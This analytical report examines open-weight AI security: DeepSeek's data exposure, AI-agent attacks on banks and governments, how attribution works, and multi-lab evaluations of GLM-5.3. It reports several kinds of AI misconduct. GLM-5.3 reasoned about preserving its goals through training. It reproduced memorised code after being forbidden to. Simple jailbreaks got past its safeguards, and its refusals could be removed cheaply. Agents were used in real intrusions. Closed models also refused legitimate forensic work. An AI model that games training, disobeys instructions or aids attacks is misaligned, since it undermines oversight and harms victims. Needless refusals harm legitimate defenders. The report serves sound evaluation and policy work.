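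All these faults are in DeepSeek's service and app, not in the model weights, which contain no customer logs and open no network connections. If a company runs R1 on its own servers, its prompts never reach DeepSeek, so an open database at DeepSeek cannot expose them. Even two congressional committees that are highly critical of Chinese models acknowledged that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when a company runs the models on American servers, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

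A company that hosts a model itself has to secure its own logs, and it can leave them exposed, as DeepSeek did. Self-hosting also does not fix any weakness in the model's weights. For example, a self-hosted agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email can still send its owner's files to an attacker.

DeepSeek could close its exposed database for everyone at once, but R1's weak refusals remain in every unmodified copy of the model. Wiz's finding is therefore strong evidence that DeepSeek's security was poor in January 2025, but weak evidence about its service today.

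### Why nobody can count the users

The harm a faulty model can do depends partly on how many people use it. In September 2025, NIST announced that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites had risen nearly 1,000% since January. The increase is clear evidence of growing interest, but downloads don't measure how many people use the models.

Suppose a company downloads a model once, copies it to 500 servers and uses it to answer 80,000 customers a day, while a student runs a program 500 times in a month that downloads the same model each time. The site hosting the model records one download for the company and 500 for the student.

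The November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China gives some idea of the use that download figures don't measure. Three American companies gave the committees documents and briefings about their use of Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, a count that excludes smaller uses.

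Spending doesn't reveal this use, because neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything. Product names don't reveal it either. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Network traffic can also fail to reveal use. The committees learned from procurement records that a Chinese military project called for models from four developers to run on a network cut off from the internet.

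Modified copies are even harder to count. An exact copy of a file can be identified by a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, but even slight retraining changes the model's weights and therefore the fingerprint. Comparing the two sets of weights may show that one model came from the other, but companies that sell products built on modified models usually keep those weights private.

These obstacles support the committees' finding that much of the use is hard to track, but they also make it hard to tell how widespread the use is. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) quotes the committees' description of the three companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive". Examples from three large technology companies cannot show what share of American businesses use these models.

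*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who called the committees' inquiry politically driven. Politics may well explain why the committees investigated Chinese models, but the usage figures came from the companies, which had little reason to exaggerate their reliance on them to two hostile committees.

### Attacks traced to open-weight models

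In July 2025, CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, described malware called LameHug that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands for collecting information from infected computers. Investigators could identify the model because the malware contained the model's name and the prompts. The following month, the security firm ESET reported ransomware that ran OpenAI's gpt-oss on private machines. It turned out to be a research prototype from New York University, so finding a malicious program does not by itself show that anyone has used it in an attack.

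By 2026, attackers were using models as agents. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attacker in Zhuhai, China, who gave tasks to a DeepSeek agent through Telegram. In one session in May, the agent tried to exploit a flaw in the program Langflow. It found 84 installations, only one of them vulnerable, and its attack on that one failed. Unit 42 recovered no further instructions from the attacker, but the agent went on to compare ten other kinds of software and chose n8n, a workflow program. It examined about 40 Chinese systems and found three running vulnerable versions, but the attack needed a web form open without a login, and the agent found none.

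The attacker had more success with conventional manual methods, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. The case is good evidence that a DeepSeek agent could search for targets and change its plan, but the confirmed damage came from the manual attacks.

Another campaign, in June 2026, did more harm. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), by the security firm Hunt.io, describes how attackers broke into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan and into two Taiwanese companies. They took government employees' names and national identity numbers from the Thai system. DeepSeek V4 Pro planned the attacks and wrote scripts, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the commands. In September, Hunt.io reported a separate campaign in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*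 (2026). Its most serious known break-in was at a district government in Beijing, so China also has reason to worry about such attacks.

The best-known case is a campaign of attacks on South Korean financial institutions that began in late September. The attacks exposed data on at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions, according to Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*. CrowdStrike linked the campaign to ARTEX, an open-source Chinese program that uses AI to test a network's defences. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, along with xAI's Grok 4.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose role in real attacks is disputed.

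The attacker may have been an amateur. They asked an AI model to write them a security researcher's résumé, giving their age as 26 and their university as South China University of Technology. Huxiu's *当黑客也开始“有问题问AI”* (2026) concluded from such details that the attacker was a student and a novice. If so, the case suggests that AI can help a novice steal customer data from several banks. But investigators have not confirmed the attacker's identity, and nobody knows how far the same person would have got without AI. *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's view that poor security at the banks was also to blame.

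### How investigators identify the model

The developer of a closed model usually has records of an attacker's requests. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, from November 2025, used the volume and pattern of requests to estimate how much of an attack Claude had carried out. If an attacker runs downloaded weights, the only such records are on the attacker's own machines.

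The three best-documented cases from 2026 came to light because attackers left their machines open, almost the same error DeepSeek had made with its database. Hunt.io found the June campaign's files, including hundreds of outputs from AI models, in a folder that anyone on the internet could read. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) describes a similar discovery by CrowdStrike. In Unit 42's case, the AI agent exposed the files by mistake when it responded to a command sent over Telegram by starting a file server in the attacker's main folder. The files included the attacker's passwords for AI services, target lists and session records.

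A victim's records show which commands an attacker ran but seldom which model wrote them. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The company recorded more than 17,000 of the agent's actions but still could not tell whether the attacker had used a hosted model or a downloaded one, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Five days later, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had said its own model was responsible. If the agent had run on downloaded weights, no developer would have had records to check.

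Even when an attacker's files survive, investigators can credit the wrong model, because a session record labelled "Claude" may contain another model's work. Claude Code is a harness that can run other companies' models, and CrowdStrike found that some of the South Korean attacker's Claude Code sessions used GLM-5.3 and Grok.

Missing records can also distort the evidence from incidents. The attacker Unit 42 investigated had set OpenAI's Codex not to store its responses, so investigators recovered no Codex conversations. They did find signs that Codex had been used in the folders where the attacker developed attacks. DeepSeek's role may look larger than it was because its records survived.

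None of these real attacks clearly involved a self-hosted model. LameHug reached Qwen through Hugging Face's hosting service. The attacker in Unit 42's report used DeepSeek's own developer service, and the South Korean attacker probably went through a reseller. Hunt.io does not report how the June attackers reached DeepSeek. A hosting company can keep logs and ban users. OpenAI, for example, disabled an account it believed belonged to the attacker in Unit 42's report.

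The House committees' chairmen presented the South Korean attack as an early warning about Chinese open-weight models. The reported facts fit a narrower warning about hosting services that monitor their customers poorly. Open weights still make that problem harder to solve, because an attacker banned by DeepSeek can buy access to the same model from another host. Withdrawing an attack tool is similarly limited in its effect, because existing copies remain available. Huxiu reports that ARTEX's developer stopped publishing its source code on 8 October, when hundreds of copies already existed.

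### Defensive use

Hugging Face also needed AI to investigate its own breach. It first sent the attacker's commands and programs to leading closed models through their hosted services, but the safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, where it helped reconstruct the order of events, list the passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimated that the work took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model on its own servers also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving its systems.

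GLM-5.2 was useful here partly because it would handle attack code, the same behavior that had worried CAISI. A tester who counts only refusals of harmful requests will miss the harm done by refusing legitimate ones.

One company's experience cannot show which effect is larger. Hugging Face distributes open-weight models, so it has an interest in showing their value. But it had tried closed models first, and it described a specific failure that their developers could check. It advised other defenders to choose and vet, before an attack, a model they can run themselves.

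Comparing attackers' and defenders' published successes would be misleading, because defenders who use a model well can gain customers by describing it, while successful attackers have strong reasons to stay silent.

### General obstacles to monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), collects the problems that people meet when they try to monitor AI after release. It draws on three workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. The report records expert opinion and does not measure how common each problem is.

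A developer does not know how customers use its model unless the companies that build products with it monitor that use and share what they find. These companies often have reasons not to share, since their logs may contain personal data and they may have promised customers confidentiality in their contracts. Even an employer may not know which AI services its staff use on their own devices.

All this applies to closed models too, but a closed model's developer can at least see the requests that reach its servers. With open weights, one company may train the model, another modify it, a third host it and a fourth sell a product built on it. Each company sees only part of how the model is used, and the others don't have to report back to the developer. None of them can see what a criminal does with a copy run at home.

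Reporting is weak even when someone notices a problem. Rao and colleagues found no agreed definition of an "AI incident", and existing incident databases use different criteria. Workshop participants were unsure where to report bad behaviour by a model, rather than an ordinary security flaw. One remarked that knowledge of incidents depends heavily on news coverage. Such coverage favours dramatic events like bank breaches over quiet ones like a slightly less secure program written for a customer in Tibet.

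### What a short list of incidents can show

A single well-documented incident can prove that something is possible, but not how often it happens. The June campaign showed that attackers could use DeepSeek V4 Pro to help break into real government systems, which no simulated network could have shown.

An attack appears on the public list only if the victim notices it, an investigator identifies the model, and someone publishes the result. Suppose each attack with a self-hosted model has the same chance q of passing all three steps, independently of the others. The chance that the public hears of none of N attacks is

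(1 − q)^N.

If half of all such attacks become known, the public has about a 3% chance of hearing of none after five attacks. Now suppose victims notice half of the attacks, investigators can identify the model in 2% of those because the attacker left files open, and every such finding is published. Then q, the share of attacks that become known, is 1%, and the public would still have about a 5% chance of hearing of none after 300 attacks. The real value of q is unknown, but it is probably much lower for self-hosted models than for models whose provider keeps logs.

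The known cases are also a biased sample. They come from attackers who left their files open, so they probably make attackers as a group look more careless than they are. A skilled group that runs a modified model on a private network may never appear in a threat report.

Calculating a rate of harm requires the number of users as well as a list of incidents. Ten known attacks among 10,000 users would be a rate a thousand times higher than ten among ten million, but nobody can count the users of an open-weight model. A model with a longer list of incidents than another is not necessarily more dangerous, because it may be cheaper or more popular.

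Incidents are least informative about rare disasters. Suppose that without AI, a certain kind of biological attack would happen once every 50 years on average. The chance of a year without an attack would be about 98%. If a new model made such attacks ten times as frequent, that chance would still be about 82%.

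## GLM-5.3: one model assessed by several teams

Between September and November 2026, six outside organisations published assessments of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and Z.ai had already published its own scores. They all tested the same model, so the differences between their results come mostly from their methods. This is rare. Outside testers often study different models at different times, which makes it hard to tell whether the models or the methods explain a disagreement.

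### From launch to outside assessment

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after it released GLM-5.2. It held back the weights for about two weeks to run more security checks and strengthen the safeguards. At first it limited the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights.

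The table counts from 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. The exact release date is less certain, but *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) puts it more than a month before 6 October, which is consistent with 28 August.

| Published | Tester | Days after 28 August | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September | CAISI | 20 | hacking benchmarks |
| 29 September | Anthropic | 32 | exploit building, safeguards, a one-day browser trial |
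| 15 October | Apollo Research | 48 | the model's written reasoning |
| by 29 October | Irregular | about 62 | simulated attacks, obedience to instructions |
| 30 October | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 63 | exploit building |
| November | Epoch AI | 65 or more | an index of hacking ability |

People had been able to download GLM-5.3 for almost three weeks when CAISI published its report. CAISI took longer with GLM-5.2, publishing its report 31 days after the release.

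Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. Every improvement came from post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a base model to reason, use tools and follow instructions. So GLM-5.2, which people had been downloading since June, already had a base that could support much better hacking. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as released, and two months later Z.ai showed how much more a skilled team could get from the same base. Few outsiders could match Z.ai's training, but a well-funded government probably could.

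Axios reported that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise hacking tasks. The card makes the hacking ability sound more accidental than it was by calling it "emergent" and saying it developed faster than Z.ai expected. Z.ai may still have been surprised by how much the practice also improved the model's ability to exploit the flaws it found.

### Four scores on one test

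Four teams ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that CAISI had used on GLM-5.2, and each got a different figure.

| Tester | Attempts per flaw | What the figure counts | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 3 | flags earned in any of the attempts | 54.4% |
| CAISI | 3 | flags, using the best result | about 61% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 1 | flags earned in the single attempt | 52.1% |
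| Anthropic | 10 on average | attempts that produced a complete exploit | 12.2% |

A model's score can depend heavily on how the tester combines its attempts. Suppose a model attacks one flaw three times and can earn up to 16 flags each time. It earns flags 1 to 6 on the first attempt, flags 1 to 5, 7 and 8 on the second, and flags 1 to 4 and 9 on the third. Its average score is 6 flags, or 38%. Its best score is 7 flags, or 44%. If the tester counts every flag it earned at least once, its score is 9 flags, or 56%.

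Z.ai used the last of these rules, which is the most generous, but CAISI's score was still about seven points higher, and Japan's institute came within about two points of Z.ai's score with a single attempt per flaw. The most likely explanation is that both institutes' set-ups got more out of the model on each attempt. Z.ai had run GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with reasoning at the maximum setting. Even though developers want high scores on the benchmarks they publish, their figures may understate a dangerous ability.

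Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, nearly published a score for GLM-5.3 that was far too low. In the institute's first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The team checked the records and found that GLM-5.3 had never used the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so it could have written a working exploit and received no points for it. Its reasoning was also missing from most of the records.

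The team then changed three settings in the harness. It sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each step, kept newly received reasoning in the conversation, and explicitly switched on the reasoning mode. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, almost 14 times the first figure, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37. Because the team changed all three settings at once, it could not tell which mattered most.

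This case shows how misleading a low capability score can be. A tester that expected GLM-5.3 to be weak might have accepted the score of 0.61 and reported that the new model was safer than the old one. The institute had reason to doubt the score because other testers had already reported a jump in ability, and because it had measured GLM-5.2 a few weeks earlier and could see that the new result was implausible. The first team to test a model has no such warning, which is a reason for CAISI's practice of reproducing a developer's published scores before running its own tests.

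Once the harness worked, the testers agreed much more closely on how much GLM-5.3 improved over GLM-5.2 than on the absolute scores. GLM-5.3 scored 2.2 times as high as GLM-5.2 in Z.ai's figures and about 2.5 times as high in Japan's. CAISI's 61% for GLM-5.3 is also about 2.5 times the 24% for GLM-5.2 in the joint report on Kimi K3. Taking the ratio of two models' scores in the same set-up cancels out some of the set-up's effects.

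Comparisons between companies need more care. In Z.ai's card, GLM-5.3 scores 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scores 83.8%. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), from the Chinese technology site ChinaTechNews, described this as narrowly edging out Anthropic's model. The gap is about 11 of 1,507 tasks, and two equally good models would easily differ by that much. Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, as Baptista and Chen reported, and the gap between the two models on that test is far too large to be chance.

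Z.ai's third hacking benchmark, ExploitGym, has 869 tasks and a time limit. Z.ai standardized the time each model spent writing, using speeds of 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. At those speeds, GLM-5.3 can write up to 828,000 tokens in two hours and Kimi K3 up to 288,000. GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks in that time and Kimi K3 solved 36. Giving Kimi K3 six hours, or up to 864,000 tokens, allows a fairer comparison of skill. It then solved 70 tasks, which cut GLM-5.3's lead from 69 tasks to 35. Attackers who are short of time may care more about the two-hour comparison.

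### Fifty exploits against 56

Anthropic's assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), attracted the most attention. It compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release in April because of its hacking ability. Anthropic ran the tests in isolated environments, against targets created solely for them. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56.

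The success rates are 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. To see how much of this could be chance, suppose that both models have the same true success rate, and that the best estimate of it is the combined one:

p = (50 + 56) / (410 + 410) = 12.9%.

The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is then

√(p(1 − p)(1/410 + 1/410)) = 2.3 percentage points.

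The observed difference is about 0.6 of a standard error, so two equally good models would differ by six or more exploits over half the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from 3.1 points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6.1 points in Mythos Preview's. The result is consistent with equal ability, but also with Mythos Preview succeeding up to 1.6 times as often as GLM-5.3.

The calculation wrongly treats the attempts as independent and equally difficult. Ten attempts at the same flaw are likely to succeed or fail together, so a tester learns less about other software from 410 attempts on 41 flaws than from 410 attempts on 410 flaws. Anthropic could reduce this problem only by using more flaws.

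Mythos Preview's success rate of about 14% is compatible with the much higher figure reported in May, when the model had six attempts at each flaw. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) presented it as a large advance on its predecessors. It achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, or 51%, according to a Chinese translation of the post on jixiaxue 知识库 (2026). In half of the attempts, the harness prompted it to keep working or to finish before its budget ran out. A model with a 13.7% chance on each independent attempt would succeed at least once in six attempts 59% of the time. Comparing May's 51% with September's 12.2% for GLM-5.3 would therefore wrongly suggest that Mythos Preview was four times as good.

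Anthropic also tested whether models could take control of a program's execution in 100 tasks based on open-source projects. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Anthropic sees this as a threshold being crossed. On its own, the evidence is modest, because if GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were equally good and had four successes between them, there would still be about a 6% chance that all four were GLM-5.3's.

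The Japanese results make the claim much more convincing. GLM-5.3 reached the top level of ExploitBench, where the attacker controls what the program does next, on eight of the 41 flaws, and GLM-5.2 on none. If the models were equally good, GLM-5.3 would get all eight successes about 0.3% of the time. Seven of the eight were arbitrary code execution, or 17% of the flaws. The 95% interval is roughly 7% to 32%, which includes Anthropic's 12.2%.

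Anthropic has a clear interest in the subject because it sells closed models and GLM-5.3 is a much cheaper competitor. But a company protecting its sales would not usually announce that a free download nearly matches a model it considers too dangerous for general release. The finding helps Anthropic's policy position more than its marketing, because it supports the case for strict safeguards on such models. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with a five-month-old model, although a comparison with Mythos 5 would have made GLM-5.3 look further behind, as Z.ai's own ExploitBench figures do.

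### Memory and unfamiliar code

Irregular tested the officially released weights on 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that this was the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three attacks, the model got into a network through one application, built its own connections to machines it could not reach directly, and repaired its scripts when they failed. ExploitBench measures none of these abilities because each of its tasks ends with a single program.

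If the 13 scenarios are treated as a sample of similar ones, three successes give a 95% interval of 5% to 54% for the share in which GLM-5.3 would succeed at least once. Counting scenarios this way also doesn't distinguish a single success from success on every attempt. The result is good evidence that GLM-5.3 can carry an attack through several stages, but a poor guide to how reliably it does so.

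Irregular also found a reason to doubt scores on tests of finding flaws in code. It inserted flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model drew on code it had memorised. A model that remembers the original code can look for what changed, which is much easier than recognising a flaw in unfamiliar code. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the original is already in the model's weights.

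In some runs the memorised code gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached, so the 80% does not mean that four-fifths of the successes were undeserved. The model broke no rule in those tests. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly forbade GLM-5.3 to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so word for word and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular has also seen closed models rely on memorised code, so this finding alone does not show that GLM-5.3 is behind them.

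The Japanese institute raised a related concern about ExploitBench, which tests models on publicly known software flaws. Many analyses of these flaws and exploits for them are also public, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included some of this material. The institute also noted that the test runs the V8 JavaScript engine on its own, without the other protections of a real browser. An attacker who took control of the engine in a real browser would still have to get past those protections to control the computer.

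One of Anthropic's experiments partly answers both objections. A researcher gave GLM-5.3 a day with a local build of a popular browser and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Because nobody had found these flaws before, the model could not have memorised an exploit for them. This was a single trial with an expert in charge, so it shows what GLM-5.3 can do but not how often it would succeed. The benchmark results come from many attempts, but on an artificial target.

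Z.ai also used GLM-5.3 to look for unfamiliar flaws. Working with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms including Qi An Xin and Venustech, it found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, ChinaTechNews reported. The total is impressive, but it depends on how much code the partners searched and how much their own specialists contributed.

*GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, a commercial test by the security firm Semgrep, reports less dramatic results. It scored models on finding flaws with F1, a measure that rewards finding real flaws and avoiding false alarms. GLM-5.3 scored 23.8%, slightly below GLM-5.2's 26.8%. The title's comparison is accurate, since Opus 4.8 scored 23.6%, but both did worse than Kimi K3, at 36.9%. Together with the ExploitBench results, this suggests that GLM-5.3 improved much more at turning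 known flaws into attacks than at finding flaws in ordinary code. Semgrep sells its own tools, but that gives it no reason to favour GLM-5.2 over GLM-5.3.

### How far the safeguards reach

Anthropic found that simple attacks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Z.ai had announced that it screened risky requests to GLM-5.3, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights, so Z.ai had strengthened a product whose most important protections, the screening and monitoring, would not apply to copies people ran themselves.

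Claude was tested with its safeguards on, so the comparison does not show how well Anthropic trains refusals into Claude's weights. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 have the same limitation. FAR.AI tried and failed to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, which is outside evidence that Anthropic's combined protections are strong.

It is unclear whether Z.ai's safeguards got worse between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. CAISI had found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models, but GLM-5.2 also never refused CAISI's exploit-building tasks. Anthropic's attacks may have worked in a similar way, by making hacking look like legitimate work. Running the same requests and attacks on both models would show whether the safeguards got worse.

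Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals altogether at about $1,200, which is trivial for a criminal group.

### Reasoning about its own training

Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies deception and hidden goals in AI models, reports in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026) that the model occasionally reasoned, without being prompted, about how its actions during training would affect later models. It seemed to be trying to protect goals that it believed its developers wanted.

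Apollo is concerned that a model with bad goals could reason in the same way, even though the reasoning may seem harmless or helpful here. Training changes a model according to how it behaves, so a model that behaved well only to avoid being changed could keep its goals through safety training. Its good behaviour would be poor evidence of how it would act elsewhere, as with a model that recognises a test.

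The model wrote this reasoning occasionally. That shows the model considers the idea, but not that the idea changes what the model does. The model may also consider the idea without writing it down. To find out whether such reasoning affected GLM-5.3, researchers would need Z.ai's training records. Apollo specialises in this kind of behaviour and gets work when the behaviour attracts attention, but its account of GLM-5.3 is restrained and does not claim to have found a model pursuing bad goals.

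### Four months behind, or seven

CAISI's September assessment put GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading American models in hacking. Barry, writing for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put it six to seven months behind. Both judged it the strongest open-weight model at hacking. Epoch AI sells no competing model and has no mandate to promote American ones, whereas CAISI is part of the US government. Yet CAISI gave American developers the smaller lead, so a wish to flatter them does not explain the disagreement.

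Counting back from the August launch, CAISI's estimate of GLM-5.3's lag gives April, when Mythos Preview appeared, and Epoch AI's gives January or February, around the time of Opus 4.6. Epoch AI's estimate is puzzling because UK AISI had already found that the older GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's shorter tasks. If all these results belonged on one scale, GLM-5.3 would be hardly any better than GLM-5.2.

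The teams' estimates of the lag are not directly comparable, because hacking includes several skills and each team used its own mixture of tests. Z.ai's card says that GLM-5.3 improved most in the later stages of an attack, and its figures support this. The model's CyberGym score rose from 77.2% to 84.5%, while its ExploitBench score more than doubled. A team that gives exploit building a large weight will therefore find a shorter lag than a team that includes more tests of other skills. Even within one study, UK AISI's estimates for two earlier models ranged from 4 to 7 months.

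The rule for turning a score into a date can also change the estimated lag by months. Suppose the best closed model scored 40 in February, a new one scored 60 in April, and an open-weight model scores 50 in August. If the lag is measured from the first closed model to score at least 50, which appeared in April, it is four months. If it is measured from the last closed model that the open-weight model has overtaken, which appeared in February, it is six months. A straight line between the two closed models' scores reaches 50 in March, which gives a lag of five months. The effect is largest when closed models improve in sudden jumps, as they did in April 2026.

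Release dates can also understate the gap in ability between American and Chinese models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that a faster release cycle helps Chinese laboratories keep up with the frontier. If an American developer tests a finished model for two months before releasing it and a Chinese developer releases its model as soon as it is finished, a four-month gap between the releases corresponds to a six-month gap in ability. This matters little to someone defending a network, because attackers can use only the models that are available.

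Both figures are valid, but they suit different purposes. For people responsible for a browser, the shorter lag is the better one to plan around, because exploit building is the skill that threatens browsers most directly. Epoch AI's broader figure is better for judging how far Chinese open-weight models have come in hacking overall.

### Anthropic's warning and Lambert's reply

Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards gave malicious people significantly more hacking ability, although they acknowledged that defenders would benefit too. A week later, on 6 October, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, objected that there was no public evidence of harm. More than a month after Z.ai released the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open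 models.

Anthropic tested what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3, while Lambert looked at what attackers were publicly known to have done. A model can be very dangerous in a test and still cause little harm, for example because criminals already have easier methods or because most targets are better defended than a test environment. Lambert was right that a benchmark score cannot settle how much harm a model will cause.

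But 39 days is a short time to look for harm. If GLM-5.3 led on average to one publicly attributed serious attack every three months, the chance of seeing none between 28 August and 6 October would be 65%. At one a week, it would be 0.4%. The lack of known attacks was therefore good evidence against an immediate wave of attacks that investigators could trace to the model, but weak evidence against anything slower.

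The attacks on South Korean banks had begun about a week before Lambert's reply, though GLM-5.3's role in them is disputed. They do not refute the reply, but they show how quickly a claim that no attacks are known can go out of date.

Neither side's evidence is enough to decide whether developers should publish such models. The decision also depends on how much defenders gain and on what attackers could do with the models that were already available. A useful test of the added danger would compare how far similar teams get against the same realistic target with GLM-5.2, with GLM-5.3 and with no AI.

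### What Z.ai's two weeks left out

Z.ai published more about GLM-5.3's hacking ability than it had about GLM-5.2's. The GLM-5.3 card includes results on three hacking benchmarks and a description of how Z.ai ran them, so the Japanese institute could compare its own figure with Z.ai's. But none of the card's 16 benchmarks measures refusals, resistance to jailbreaks or agent hijacking. In the card, Z.ai also gives no results from the two weeks of safety testing and does not say whether it changed the model because of them.

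The most detailed public account of the partners' work covers the vulnerabilities they found. These findings show how useful GLM-5.3 is to defenders, but finding flaws in Android or Windows does not test whether the model refuses to help a criminal. Most of this work must have been done before the delay, because ChinaTechNews had published the total number of vulnerabilities by 17 August, when the delay had barely begun.

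Z.ai had obvious reasons to publicise the results it chose. Its Hong Kong-listed shares rose more than 2,000% between January and late June, partly because of enthusiasm for GLM-5.2. A delay on safety grounds can also work as advertising, because customers may infer that the model is unusually powerful. However, the shares fell 3.6% on the day of the announcement.

Some of the outside evaluators' main findings were easy to make, and Z.ai very probably could have made them. Anyone who ran Irregular's scenarios would have noticed that the model never refused, and Anthropic described its methods for bypassing the safeguards as simple. Testing would not have taken long either. The Japanese institute's final run of GLM-5.3 on all 41 ExploitBench tasks took about 74 hours and cost an estimated $679, so a developer could repeat a test of that size several times in two weeks. Either Z.ai did not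 look for these weaknesses, or it found them and released the weights anyway. The second choice would be defensible if Z.ai thought attackers would remove the refusals regardless, but it has not made that argument publicly.

The model's use of forbidden memorised code and its reasoning about training are harder to find, because someone has to suspect them and read long records of the model's work. A two-week check could reasonably miss them. Z.ai was still better placed than any outsider to investigate, since it had the training records and earlier versions of the model.

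OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting software flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.ai's restrictions were temporary. Its "trusted access" programme could control who used GLM-5.3's hacking functions only until Z.ai released the weights. The two weeks before the release gave the chosen partners time to find and report some flaws before everyone else had the same tool, but software makers often need longer to fix a flaw and get the fix to their users.

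## What can be done with a finding after release

The outside assessments of GLM-5.3 appeared from three weeks to more than two months after the model was first available to download. By then nobody could stop the release, but a late finding can still change what the developer does next, who uses the model and how well its potential victims are protected.

| Response | Who benefits | Effect on copies already downloaded |
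|---|---|---|
| The developer fixes the next version | people who switch to it | none, unless the owner replaces the copy |
| A host adds filters or drops the model | the host's customers and people they might attack | none on other machines |
| A buyer or government bars the model | the organisations under the ban | they can delete their own copies, if they can find them |
| Defenders repair the software it could attack | everyone who installs the repairs | the copies still work but can do less damage |
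| A regulator orders a withdrawal or recall | people who would have obtained the model later | depends on each owner's cooperation |

A criminal who has the weights can ignore every response in the table except the defenders' repairs.

### Fixing the next version

The clearest case of a developer acting on an outside finding involves DeepSeek's service rather than a model. Wiz privately told DeepSeek about its open database, and DeepSeek promptly closed it.

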